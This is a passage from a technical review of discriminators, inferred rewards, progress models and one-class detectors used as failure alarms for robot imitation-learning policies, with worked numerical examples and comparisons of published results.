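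Their own method, DiffAIL, recognised 92.8% to 98.8%. Its discriminator is a *diffusion model*, a network trained to predict the noise added to a data point. The score is exp(−error), where the error is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise. A perfect prediction gives a score of 1, and an error of 0.69 gives 0.5. Training lowers the error on expert pairs and raises it on policy pairs. To do this well, the network has to represent what expert pairs look like, whereas an ordinary classifier can rely on any feature that separates the two datasets.

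The test is lenient because all the expert trajectories for a task came from the same trained policy, so the new ones closely resembled the old. It also does not show whether the discriminator can detect failures, since Wang and colleagues scored only expert behaviour. A discriminator that always output 0.5 would recognise 100% of the expert pairs but never detect a failure.

Wang and colleagues also compared the discriminator's total reward with the true reward, a more direct test of whether scores track performance. For DiffAIL the correlation was at least 0.97 in every task. For GAIL it was 0.97, 0.92 and 0.54 in three tasks and −0.89 in the fourth, where the discriminator gave lower totals to better performance. This may be partly because the discriminator changes during training, so the same behaviour scores differently early and late. Such changes would also be a problem for an alarm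 with a fixed cut-off.

### Training a policy against a frozen scorer

An engineer can save a copy of the discriminator halfway through training, when it still separates the ditch from the road, to try to avoid the equilibrium problem. By then, training has already pushed the policy towards high scores on that copy, so the policy may have learned to exploit any errors the copy makes.

Huang and colleagues raise this concern about a simple version of their own method, which learns from demonstrations that contain states but no actions. The simple version trains a diffusion model on the expert's transitions, freezes it, and rewards the policy for transitions on which the model's error is low. They warn that a policy can find states that differ drastically from the expert's but still have low error, so their full method keeps training the model on both expert and policy transitions.

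In experiments on eight tasks, including mazes, object manipulation and driving from images, the frozen version learned poorly in most of them and did well only at closing a drawer. This fits the warning but doesn't prove it, because a policy can also learn poorly from an uninformative reward. The frozen model was also trained only on expert data. A frozen discriminator trained with failures among its negatives should have fewer blind spots, though it would probably still have some.

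A scorer used as an alarm can be safely frozen only if nobody trains the policy to optimize its score. FIRE meets this condition because the policy's loss never contains the discriminator's score, although the discriminator does influence which corrections the human provides. A fault in the discriminator can therefore cause missed failures, but training does not push the policy toward those failures.

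### A driving monitor that keeps the discriminator

Patel, Saridena and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy*, built an alarm from an adversarially trained discriminator. Their generator receives a camera image and random noise and proposes a steering command. The discriminator receives an image and a command and outputs an *energy*, which is low for a correct command and high for a wrong one, the reverse of D. Its loss is

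energy(true command) + max(0, m − energy(generated command))

so training lowers the energy of the human driver's commands and raises that of the generator's until it reaches the margin m. The generator exists only to supply negatives, and Patel and colleagues discard it after training.

For each new image, the monitor computes the energy of many evenly spaced steering commands and raises an alarm if the controller's actual command is too far from the one with the lowest energy. Suppose the energy is lowest at 0.10 to the right and the controller steers 0.05 to the left. The deviation is 0.15, which would trigger an alarm with a threshold of 0.1. This comparison still works if all the energies for an image are too high or too low, an error that would make a fixed cut-off on the energy itself unreliable.

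The equilibrium argument is weaker here for two reasons. First, the monitored controller is a separate system that was never trained to fool the discriminator. Second, the energy is the squared difference between the command and a prediction based on the image, so commands far from the prediction tend to have a high energy even if the generator never proposes them. If the prediction depends mainly on the image, the monitor is in effect a second steering network that checks the first, much like a two-member ensemble. It would share an ensemble's weakness on unfamiliar images, where the command with the lowest energy may not be safe.

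A companion monitor checks for the opposite problem, where the command is correct but the vehicle doesn't respond properly, perhaps because the road is slippery. It predicts the next camera image for each of 15 steering commands and tests whether the prediction closest to the real image came from the command that was given.

Patel and colleagues staged two crashes with a small indoor vehicle. A human driver overrode the controller, going straight where the corridor turned right in one crash and steering left into a wall where the corridor was straight in the other. In both, the plotted deviation rose as the commands became wrong. In examples of normal driving, the lowest-energy command was close to the human's. The experiment shows that an adversarially trained discriminator can work as an alarm, but two deliberate steering errors are too few to estimate its detection rate or false alarm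 rate, and the paper reports neither.

### Weighting recorded data

A discriminator can also be used to weight each recorded example when a policy learns from a fixed dataset. This helps when there are few expert demonstrations but many recordings of mixed quality. Weighting lets the policy learn from the good parts of those recordings, which it would miss by cloning only the demonstrations, and reduces the influence of the mistakes it would copy by cloning everything.

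In DWBC, Xu and colleagues train a discriminator with the positive-unlabelled correction and multiply the cloning loss of each mixed-quality example by 1/(1 − D). They limit D to the range from 0.1 to 0.9, so the weight runs from 1.1 for a clearly non-expert pair to 10 for a very expert-like one. The discriminator also takes as input the log-probability that the current policy assigns to the recorded action. A good policy assigns high probabilities to expert actions, which helps the discriminator identify them, and a better discriminator gives the policy better weights. Because the negatives are a fixed dataset, the scores don't move towards 0.5 as the policy improves. DWBC had the best result on 27 of 36 simulated benchmarks.

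With the extra input, Xu and colleagues could reuse the trained discriminator to choose between policies without running them. They gave it expert state-action pairs along with each candidate policy's log-probabilities, then averaged the scores. With nine candidates in each of three tasks, the averages ranked almost every pair of policies correctly. This is useful before deployment, but it only measures how well a policy imitates the expert in states the expert visited. A policy that imitates well there but fails after drifting into other states would still get a high score.

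Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* that weighting single state-action pairs by their resemblance to the expert gives too little weight to behaviour that starts outside the expert's data, including the actions that would bring a robot back. An alarm has the same problem when it flags a sensible correction from an awkward position. The researchers instead train a discriminator on states alone, use it to find expert-like states in the mixed recordings, and keep the actions that led to them. This outperformed earlier methods on 20 of 21 benchmarks.

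*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (Yan, Schwing and Wang) presents TAILO, which also scores states alone. It looks further ahead by weighting each step with the discounted sum of (D/(1 − D))^1.25 over that state and all later states in the recording. A state that scores 0.9 contributes 15.6 before discounting, one that scores 0.5 contributes 1, and one that scores 0.1 contributes 0.06. With the usual discount of 0.998 per step, a state 100 steps later still counts for 82% of its full value, so clumsy steps receive high weights if they lead to expert-like states. An alarm cannot use this information, because during a rollout the later states have not happened yet.

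Yoon and Seo first train a policy on recorded data, weighted by the density ratio D/(1 − D), and continue the weighting while the robot is in use. Whenever their separate density measure detects a shift, the system treats the robot's recent experience as additional mixed-quality data, updates the discriminator, and clones the experience with the new weights. The discriminator's update gives the least weight to the least familiar states.

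With strong noise added to the states of a simulated hopping robot, the policy trained on recorded data scored 62 and plain cloning scored 10, where an expert scores about 100. Without noise, both scored about 95. Some of the gain may come from the additional data rather than the weights. During operation, learning only after a detected shift gave better results than learning from all experience and cut training time by about 54%. GAIL, started from the same policy and discriminator, also improved during operation, but it improved less and was less stable.

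## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward instead of an alarm

*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes demonstrations and looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is the best available, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward and looks for the policy that collects the most of it. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) sorts imitation methods by what they fit: cloning fits the expert's policy, inverse reinforcement learning a reward function, and adversarial imitation the expert's occupancy measure.

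A reward can remain useful after the circumstances change. If someone moves the plate or replaces the gripper, the cloned movements may be wrong, but a reward for having the block on the plate still describes the task, and the robot can practise with it. Using the reward as an alarm, which would halt the robot whenever the reward is low, is difficult because demonstrations don't uniquely determine the reward.

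### The maximum-entropy version

Many rewards explain the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, including the expert's. Human demonstrators also make mistakes, so a sensible reward won't make every demonstrated step optimal. *Maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning allows for this by assuming that the expert takes better trajectories more often, but not always. If actions have predictable results, the probability of a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) is

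P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ))

An expert choosing among three routes with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would take them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The algorithm searches for the reward that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. A variant called maximum causal entropy covers tasks in which actions have random results.

In the classic form, the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen by the engineer, such as "the gripper is above the plate". The algorithm starts with initial weights, computes the maximum-entropy policy for them, and compares how often each feature occurs in that policy's rollouts and in the demonstrations. If the gripper is above the plate for an average of 12 steps per demonstration but 5 per policy rollout, the algorithm raises that feature's weight. It repeats this process until the averages match. The method is slow because every round requires solving a full reinforcement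 learning problem.

### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Maximum entropy deals with noisy experts, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in the reward. Suppose a robot moves from A to B and then from B to the goal, earning 0 for the first step and 1 for the second. Now choose any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and add Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. With Φ(B) = 5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, the rewards change as follows:

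| | Original reward | Reward with Φ(B) = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Step from A to B | 0 | 5 |
| Step from B to the goal | 1 | −4 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |
| Future reward from B | 1 | −4 |

The total is the same because the robot gains 5 on entering B and loses 5 on leaving. This happens on any route through B, so the best policy is also the same. But an alarm with a cut-off at 0 would now halt the robot during a perfect second step. The same would happen with a cut-off on expected future reward, which also drops to −4 at B.

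Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recall a general theorem from 1999. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where the potential Φ is any function of the state, never changes the best policy. If the dynamics are unknown, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve it. We therefore can't tell from demonstrations which potential, if any, an inferred reward contains.

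The potential shifts the future reward of every action in a given state by the same amount, so comparisons between those actions don't change. The *advantage* of an action, which is its expected future reward minus the value of the state, is therefore the same in both versions of the chain.

### From GAIL to a reusable reward

Researchers often group GAIL with inverse reinforcement learning. Ablett and colleagues, for example, describe Discriminator-Actor-Critic, a descendant of GAIL, as based on inverse reinforcement learning. The grouping has a historical basis, since Ho and Ermon derived GAIL by asking which policy results from inferring a reward and then optimising it. GAIL also alternates between updating something that acts as a reward and improving a policy.

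However, a successful GAIL discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything the expert does, so a new robot trained on its reward would learn nothing about the task. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, add that the expert's trajectories may not receive the highest total reward from the discriminator, as with the policy that put the block back and picked it up again. They propose the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is negative for scores below 0.5, so repeating a mistake no longer increases the total reward. This removes the bias, but the reward still becomes constant (at 0) when imitation succeeds.

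Fu and colleagues instead change the form of the discriminator. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy assigns to the action. The program can compute it directly from the policy, so the network only has to learn f. When the policy matches the expert, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but that now requires exp f(s,a) = π(a|s). If the expert moves right 90% of the time and left 10% in some state, f is log 0.9 = −0.11 for right and log 0.1 = −2.30 for left. So f is still higher for moving right, even though D is the same for both actions.

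In the maximum-entropy setting, these log-probabilities are the advantages. They depend on the environment in which the expert worked, so they may mislead a robot in a different one. (They would also defeat a cut-off at 0, since even the expert's favourite action scores −0.11.) To get a reward that transfers, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The part g is meant to recover the true reward, and h the value of each state, which is the reward the expert can still expect from there. The terms with h have the form of a potential, so they can absorb the shaping and keep it out of g. Under certain assumptions, both parts are correct up to an added constant:

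- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Each action has a predictable result.
- Training reaches the ideal solution.
- The dynamics are *decomposable*. Two states are linked if the robot can reach either of them in one step from some third state, and chains of such links must connect all the states.

The chain from A to the goal violates the last assumption, because A leads only to B and B only to the goal. Rewards of 5 in A and −4 in B depend only on the state, so g can represent them. If the robot could also wait in A, the shaped reward there would be 0 for waiting and 5 for moving to B. A function of the state alone can't represent both, so g could no longer contain that potential.

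Fu and colleagues tested the split by changing the environment after learning the reward. In one task, they disabled and shrank two front legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn and crawl forward on its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact robot scored −59. Without such a change, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well, but the state-only restriction could lower AIRL's score, as it did on a simulated running robot, from 1,840 to 892.

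Even when every assumption holds, the unknown constant remains. Adding 10 to the reward for every step doesn't change which policy is best if all rollouts have the same length, but it could prevent an alarm with a cut-off at 0 from going off.

### Reward, future reward and density ratio as alarms

Suppose the engineer sets the reward directly, so there is no ambiguity. The robot gets 1 when it places the block on the plate and 0 at every other step, without discounting. The expected future reward before placement is then the probability that it will succeed.

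Two cases show how the possible alarm signals differ. In the first, the arm carries the block around the back of the plate, a route the expert never used, and places it correctly. In the second, the block has slid 1 cm beyond the arm's reach. The scene looks familiar because the block is only slightly further away than in some demonstrations, but the robot can no longer succeed.

| Ideal signal | Unfamiliar route to the goal | Block just out of reach |
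|---|---|---|
| Reward for the current step | 0 until placement, as on any route: no false alarm | 0, as in any normal step: missed |
| Expected future reward | 1: no false alarm | 0: caught |
| Density ratio, expert to non-expert | 0 if the route is in the non-expert data: false alarm; otherwise undefined | 0 if such states are in the non-expert data: caught; otherwise undefined |

The reward for the current step shows whether the robot has finished, which is of little use for predicting failure. The advantage doesn't help once the block is out of reach, because every action is then equally useless.

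Expected future reward gives the right result in both cases, but only if it is calculated for the policy that is running. If the block tips over, the expert might recover 95% of the time and the clone 10%. AIRL's h would ideally reflect the expert's 95%, so an alarm based on it would not go off, even though the clone would probably fail to recover.

Learning to predict success from demonstrations alone is also hard. None of them shows a block out of reach, so a network trained on them could easily predict success in that case. A planner with an accurate model of the arm can work out without an example that the block is unreachable, which is a benefit of keeping the reward separate from the policy. Without such a model, the learner needs records of failures.

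### Learning a reward from failures

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended the maximum causal entropy method to use failed demonstrations as well as successful ones. Of the methods in this family, theirs is the closest to a discriminator trained on failures. Each feature gets two weights, and the reward uses their sum. The first weight draws the policy towards the successful demonstrations in the usual way. The second pushes it away from the failures:

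w_F = (μ_π − μ_F) / λ

Here μ_π is how often the feature occurs in the policy's rollouts, μ_F is how often it occurs in the failed demonstrations, and λ controls how much the failures count. Suppose a mobile robot is within half a metre of a person for 8 steps in the average failed demonstration, but for only 3 under the current policy. With λ = 10, the second weight is (3 − 8)/10 = −0.5, which penalises getting close. If the robot faces the target for 6 steps in both cases, the second weight for that feature is 0.

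This allows for partial failures. A robot that reaches its target but hits someone on the way did many things right, and the first weight still rewards those features if the successful demonstrations share them. The algorithm starts with a large λ, so the failures have almost no effect at first. It then lowers λ gradually, because sudden changes in the second weight can make learning oscillate.

In a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a target and avoid a moving obstacle, the method that also learns from failed demonstrations scored higher than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the expert's true reward. This held even when the failed demonstrations also reached the target. The method with failures inferred a low reward around the obstacle, while the ordinary method inferred a flat reward there, so an alarm based on the ordinary method's reward would give no warning of a collision.

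Shiarlis and colleagues also collected 47 demonstrations of an expert steering a telepresence robot politely around a person. For safety, they recorded 59 failures in a simulator, deliberately making the robot run into people, follow them or stand beside them. The true reward was unknown, so they inferred one reward from each dataset, treated both as the truth, and generated new demonstrations from them. As before, using failures brought the policy closer to the expert's reward. It made little difference to how strongly the policy avoided the failures, probably because imitating good behaviour was already enough. The experiment tests how well the method recovers rewards inferred by an algorithm, not whether people would find the robot polite.

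Unlike a discriminator for state-action pairs, this method compares averages over whole demonstrations, so nobody has to mark where a failure began. But it needs hand-chosen features and a model of how the world responds to each action. The telepresence task required 1,401 features and 837,808 states. Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a neural network for the reward, and *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does not need a model of the world. *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) goes back to using a discriminator, which measures how much the agent's behaviour differs from past failures, and uses the result as a reward at every step.

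### Progress models as failure detectors

Most recent reward models for robots avoid the ambiguity by fixing the scale in advance. Given the instruction and a video of the robot, they estimate how much of the task is complete. The training labels already contain the reward, so this isn't inverse reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) labels frame t of a successful T-frame demonstration as t/T complete. Time is a poor guide to progress in a failed attempt, so Robometer learns from failures by predicting which of two videos shows the task done better. It also trains on successful videos played partly backwards, with falling progress labels. Its training data include over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, many of them failures.

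The team tested Robometer as a failure detector on 100 rollouts of seven tasks, in scenes absent from its training data. Seventy rollouts failed, half through irreversible events such as drops and spills and half through lack of progress. The detectors looked for inconsistencies in the predicted progress over time, except for one that measured the policy's own uncertainty:

| Detector | Average F1 |
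|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.81 |
| RoboReward, another trained reward model | 0.74 |
| Uncertainty of the policy's outputs | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model | 0.33 |
| VLAC, a model that predicts actions and progress | 0.16 |

This F1 appears to differ from the standard one. With 70% failures, an alarm that always sounded would have a standard F1 of 0.82, yet VLAC flagged most rollouts and scored 0 on five of the seven tasks. The figures make sense if F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Robometer's balanced accuracy would then be at least 81%. With only 30 successes across seven tasks, Robometer's false alarm rate is very uncertain.

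A larger benchmark gives less favourable results for such models during a rollout. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or undone, and the test checked whether each evaluator's score moved in the same direction as the annotated progress from one second to the next.

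None of the evaluators tracked lost progress reliably in a test that counted only seconds in which the true state changed. Robometer detected 26% of the losses, and only 18% of the losses it predicted were real, for a standard F1 of 0.21. The general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1, 0.37. It made few false predictions but missed three quarters of the losses. The median specialised evaluator predicted a loss in a quarter of the seconds when the robot was making progress. If such errors were independent, an alarm that reacted to any predicted loss would interrupt 94% of successful rollouts with ten seconds of progress.

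Both sets of results can be right, because judging a whole rollout is easier than detecting when it goes wrong. In the benchmark, Robometer's final scores also distinguished completed tasks well. The highest-ranked tenth of rollouts contained about twice the usual share of full successes. That is useful for sorting recordings, but an operator needs a warning while there is still time to act.

Robometer detected more than half of the cases in which the robot undid its own progress, for example by knocking over a shelf of books. Placing an object in the wrong spot was harder to detect, because the movement looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction. Even the best specialised models detected at most half of these errors. No evaluator could report that the camera view was insufficient to judge progress, and many continued to report progress when no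 relevant part of the task was visible.

Scoring errors also occur at the end of a rollout. *RoboReward* (2026) shows the model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 giving five out of five to a robot that never opened a drawer and two out of five to a robot that did.

Despite these weaknesses, Liang, Lin and colleagues describe Reward-DAgger, which uses Robometer to decide when to call for a human, much as FIRE uses its discriminator. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that uses a progress model more narrowly. A vision-language model checks only whether the robot is still making progress, and a separate statistical test catches erratic behaviour by measuring how much the policy's planned actions change over time.

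## Detectors trained on successful behaviour alone

When a policy tries to place a square nut on a peg, the nut can slip out of the gripper early or late, come to rest on the peg at an angle, or never leave the table. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, recorded all of these failures from a single trained policy. Collecting enough examples of each to train a discriminator would take a long time, and the policy might still fail in a new way.

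A *one-class detector* learns only from expert or successful behaviour. It scores how much each step differs from that behaviour, so a high score is a warning, the opposite of a high D. The ensemble that Ablett and colleagues compared with FIRE was a one-class detector, because all ten of its cloned policies learned only from expert data.

### Predicting the output of a random network

*Random network distillation* (RND) needs two networks instead of ten policies. Researchers first used it in reinforcement learning, to find new states worth exploring. It works as follows:

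1. Create a network with random weights and freeze it. This *target* turns any state, or any state-action pair, into a list of numbers that have no meaning of their own.
2. Train a second network, the *predictor*, to output the same numbers as the target on successful behaviour.
3. At run time, give both networks the current input. The score is the squared distance between their outputs.

Suppose each network outputs two numbers. Above an upright block, the target outputs (0.30, −0.80) and the predictor outputs (0.32, −0.79), so the score is 0.0005. Beside a tipped block, the target outputs (0.90, 0.10). The predictor, which had no training there, outputs (0.20, −0.50), so the score is 0.85. Such a large error is not guaranteed, because a predictor can happen to match the target where it had no training. The results therefore depend on the design of the two networks.

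Xu and colleagues call RND a *one-class discriminator*, which is slightly confusing because an ordinary discriminator compares two datasets and RND has only one. Without a second dataset, its score has no natural cut-off. On the road with the ditch, D is 0 in the ditch and undefined on the far side. RND should give a high score in both places, because the expert visits neither. Its scores would also stay the same if the policy stopped driving into the ditch, or if the engineer collected nine times as much non-expert data.

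### Turning observations into noise

Flow-based detectors aim to measure how densely the successful data cover the area around the current observation. *Flow matching* trains a network to move points gradually between real data and random noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The score that Xu and colleagues propose, logpZO, uses it like this:

1. Take an observation O from the successful data and a random noise sample Z.
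2. Choose a point a fraction s of the way along the straight line between them, O + s(Z − O).
3. Train the network f to output the direction Z − O when it receives this point and s.
4. At run time, start from the new observation and take one full step in the direction the network gives: Z′ = O + f(O, 0).
5. The score is the squared length of Z′.

A familiar observation should end up near the centre of the noise distribution and an unfamiliar one far out, where noise is rare. An alternative, lopO, computes the likelihood of the observation itself. This requires an integral that is hard to estimate when an observation contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, add that flow models often give anomalous images a higher likelihood than normal ones.

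Because logpZO takes a single step, it is more like RND than its name suggests. At s = 0 the network receives only O, which contains no information about Z. The squared error is then lowest when the network outputs the average of Z − O, which is −O because the noise Z has mean zero. An ideal network would therefore give Z′ = 0 for every familiar observation, whether common or rare. On unfamiliar observations, the score measures how far Z′ is from 0, much as RND measures departures from its target network, so it is not strictly a density.

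### Gains and losses compared with a two-class discriminator

A one-class detector learns from successful behaviour alone, so it can be trained without making the robot fail. It is also meant to give a high score in states that appear in no dataset, though such states are not always failures.

A one-class detector that uses a camera would probably raise a false alarm at the new tablecloth. Whether it flags the clumsy success depends on which successes it was trained on. Human demonstrations contain no jerky movements, so a detector trained on them may flag the clone's style, but one trained on the clone's own successful rollouts should not.

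The main disadvantage of training only on successes is that the detector can miss failures that look almost normal. If the robot drops the block a centimetre from its usual place, the detector's score may rise no more than if a cup in the background had moved a centimetre, because nothing in the successful data shows that the block's position matters and the cup's doesn't. Unlike a one-class detector, a discriminator can learn this difference from examples of dropped blocks, and it can keep improving on a failure that happens every day.

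### Choosing a threshold from successful rollouts

These scores have no natural cut-off, so most recent detectors set the threshold by *conformal prediction*. The engineer collects N successful rollouts of the policy that were not used to train the detector, and records the highest score in each. These N scores are sorted from lowest to highest. For an acceptable false alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

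Suppose nine successes have peaks of 2.1, 2.4, 2.5, 2.8, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.6, and α is 20%. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth-smallest peak, 3.9. If a tenth success comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 20%. Nine successes cannot support a limit below 10%, and a limit of 5% needs at least 19. Because the method uses peaks, the limit applies to whole rollouts and already accounts for false alarms at any step.

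The limit applies to the false alarm rate averaged over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 19 successes and a 5% limit, about one set in seven would produce a threshold with a true false alarm rate above 10%. The guarantee also assumes *exchangeability*, which here means that new successes come from the same conditions as the calibration rollouts. New lighting or a retrained policy can break this assumption.

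The calibration limits false alarms but does not guarantee what share of failures the detector catches. A detector that gave each rollout a random score would respect the 5% limit on false alarms and catch 5% of failures. The calibration works with any score, including a discriminator's, so the limit is not specific to one-class detectors. FIRE could have used it instead of adjusting β, although its discriminator changes after every rollout and would need recalibrating each time.

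A single threshold can be too blunt if normal scores rise and fall during a task. Suppose they average 1 while the arm approaches the block and 4 while it grasps it. A constant threshold has to be above 4, so it would miss a score of 3 during the approach. FAIL-Detect, the system that Xu and colleagues built around scores such as logpZO, uses a threshold that varies with time. It computes the average score at each step from one part of the calibration set. From the other part, it finds how far above this average successful rollouts rise, and sets the margin so that a share of about 1 − α of them stay below the threshold throughout. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would measure how far the scores fall below the average.)

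### Comparing successive plans

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) monitors the policy's planned actions instead of its observations. Many recent policies are *generative*, meaning they draw each action at random from a learned distribution. They plan a chunk of future actions, execute the first few and plan again, so successive chunks overlap.

STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency) samples many action chunks at each planning step and measures how much the distribution over the overlapping actions has changed since the previous step. It adds up these changes over the rollout and raises an alarm when the sum passes a conformal threshold. The sum grows quickly if, for example, the policy switches back and forth between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

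STAC can't detect a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one that stalls or steadily carries an object to the wrong place. Agia and colleagues therefore built Sentinel, which combines this statistical test with a progress check. The combination detected over 97% of failures, 18% more than either part alone.

A running total is also more likely to flag long rollouts. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) found that cumulative scores recognised failed rollouts mainly because these lasted longer. A timer would exploit the same weakness in FIRE's evaluation. In the simulated tests of FAIL-Detect, STAC's alarms usually came after the average time a successful rollout took to finish. STAC also took 1.45 seconds per step with 256 sampled chunks, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

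### How well FAIL-Detect found failures

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, including logpZO, RND and STAC. In simulation, robots placed a nut on a peg, put a can in a bin, passed a hammer from one arm to another, and assembled a frame. For the main policy, each task had 1,000 test rollouts in familiar conditions and 2,000 in which the camera jumped 10 cm upwards partway through. On hardware, a two-armed robot folded a towel or cleaned up a spill, with 20 to 50 test rollouts per condition. The changes in these tests included a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, a green towel instead of a white or grey one, and a person pulling the towel out of place.

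Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware when the best-performing score was used in each case. An engineer could not know in advance which score would do best, so any single detector would do somewhat worse. The most consistent detector was logpZO, which ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons, followed by RND with 10.

Thresholds set in familiar conditions still worked in simulation after the camera moved, but on hardware they caused many more false alarms because the changed conditions broke the exchangeability assumption. Most scores became less accurate in those conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful rollout, even though the policies still succeeded in 52% to 76% of attempts.

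Calibrating on successes from the changed conditions helped, but someone has to notice the change and collect successful rollouts before the alarm becomes useful. Xu and colleagues suggest that some flagged successes were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures, but an operator who only wants the towel folded would still consider them false alarms.

The detectors did not always use the relevant information. Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

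### Requiring uncertain actions as well

Römer and colleagues try to reduce false alarms with FIPER, a system that raises an alarm only if both the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain. It measures unfamiliarity by applying RND to the output of the policy's image encoder, so details that the encoder discards have no effect. It measures uncertainty by sampling many action chunks and computing their *entropy*, which is high when the samples are scattered and low when they form a few tight groups.

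Entropy works better than variance for tasks with several good options. Suppose the gripper positions fall into ten equal bins. If half of the samples are in bin 2 and half in bin 9, the policy may have two good ways to grasp the object. The entropy is log 2 = 0.69 and the variance is 12.25. If the samples are spread evenly over all ten bins, the entropy rises to log 10 = 2.30, but the variance falls to 8.25.

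FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps, so a single odd image has little effect. It was tested on three simulated tasks, with 50 successful rollouts each for training and calibration, and on two real robot tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair, with 10 each. Some tests used unfamiliar conditions, such as different block sizes. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC.

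| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left unflagged | Time of alarm, as share of maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both signs | Separate quantile at each step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Either sign | Conformal band | 98% | 18% | 8% |
| Either sign | Separate quantile at each step | 100% | 5% | 2% |

Requiring both signs clearly helps FIPER, whereas in the FIRE experiments an alarm triggered by either of two signals was usually best or close to it. The difference makes sense if each of FIPER's signs alone catches most failures but also flags many successes. However, requiring both signs means FIPER can miss a policy that is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar state.

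The headline result comes from the second row, where FIPER interrupts 35% of successful rollouts. The conformal guarantee does not cover that row's threshold, which limits false alarms at each step but not over a whole rollout. The conformal band interrupts 16%, above the target rates of 1% to 10%, probably in part because the successful test rollouts include unfamiliar conditions. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window and threshold type using its results on the test environments, so all the methods may do worse on a new task.

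### Asking a vision-language model whether a change matters

FIDeL, a system by Rolland and colleagues, first detects anything unusual in the camera image and then asks a vision-language model whether it threatens the task. The first stage needs at most a few dozen demonstrations. It divides each image into patches and stores the average appearance and normal variation of every patch at every moment of the task.

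At run time, FIDeL compares the current image with each stored moment using *optimal transport*, which matches all the patches in the two images so that the total difference between matched patches is as small as possible. The anomaly score is the smallest total across all stored moments. Because FIDeL searches every moment, a robot doesn't look anomalous just because it works more slowly than the expert. The conformal thresholds vary by patch as well as by time.

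If enough patches exceed their thresholds, the vision-language model receives a task description, the matching image from a demonstration, the current image, and a heatmap of the unusual regions. It then classifies the anomaly as harmless or a failure. This adds knowledge missing from the data on successful behaviour, such as that a spilled cup is a failure but a person walking past in the background is harmless.

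Rolland and colleagues tested FIDeL on BotFails, their dataset of ten household and industrial tasks with both harmless anomalies and failures. A person controlled the robot in these recordings, so the failures did not come from a learned policy. The tests also included a soldering task performed by a learned policy. Detection was measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. Before any thresholds or filtering, FIDeL scored 70.5% on BotFails and 86.7% on soldering, compared with 65.2% and 82.6% for logpZO.

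The filter matters when only real failures count as positives. With it, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of failures and left 74.8% of the other images unflagged, and on BotFails it was 17.4 percentage points more accurate than existing systems. These rates are per image, so an alarm that stopped the robot at the first flagged image would probably interrupt far more than a quarter of successful rollouts.

FIDeL has difficulty detecting mistakes in the order of actions. If a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong sequence, every image may match some moment in a demonstration. Running the vision-language model also takes a lot of computation, so frequent anomalies would slow the system down.

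### Monitoring how a surgical scene changes

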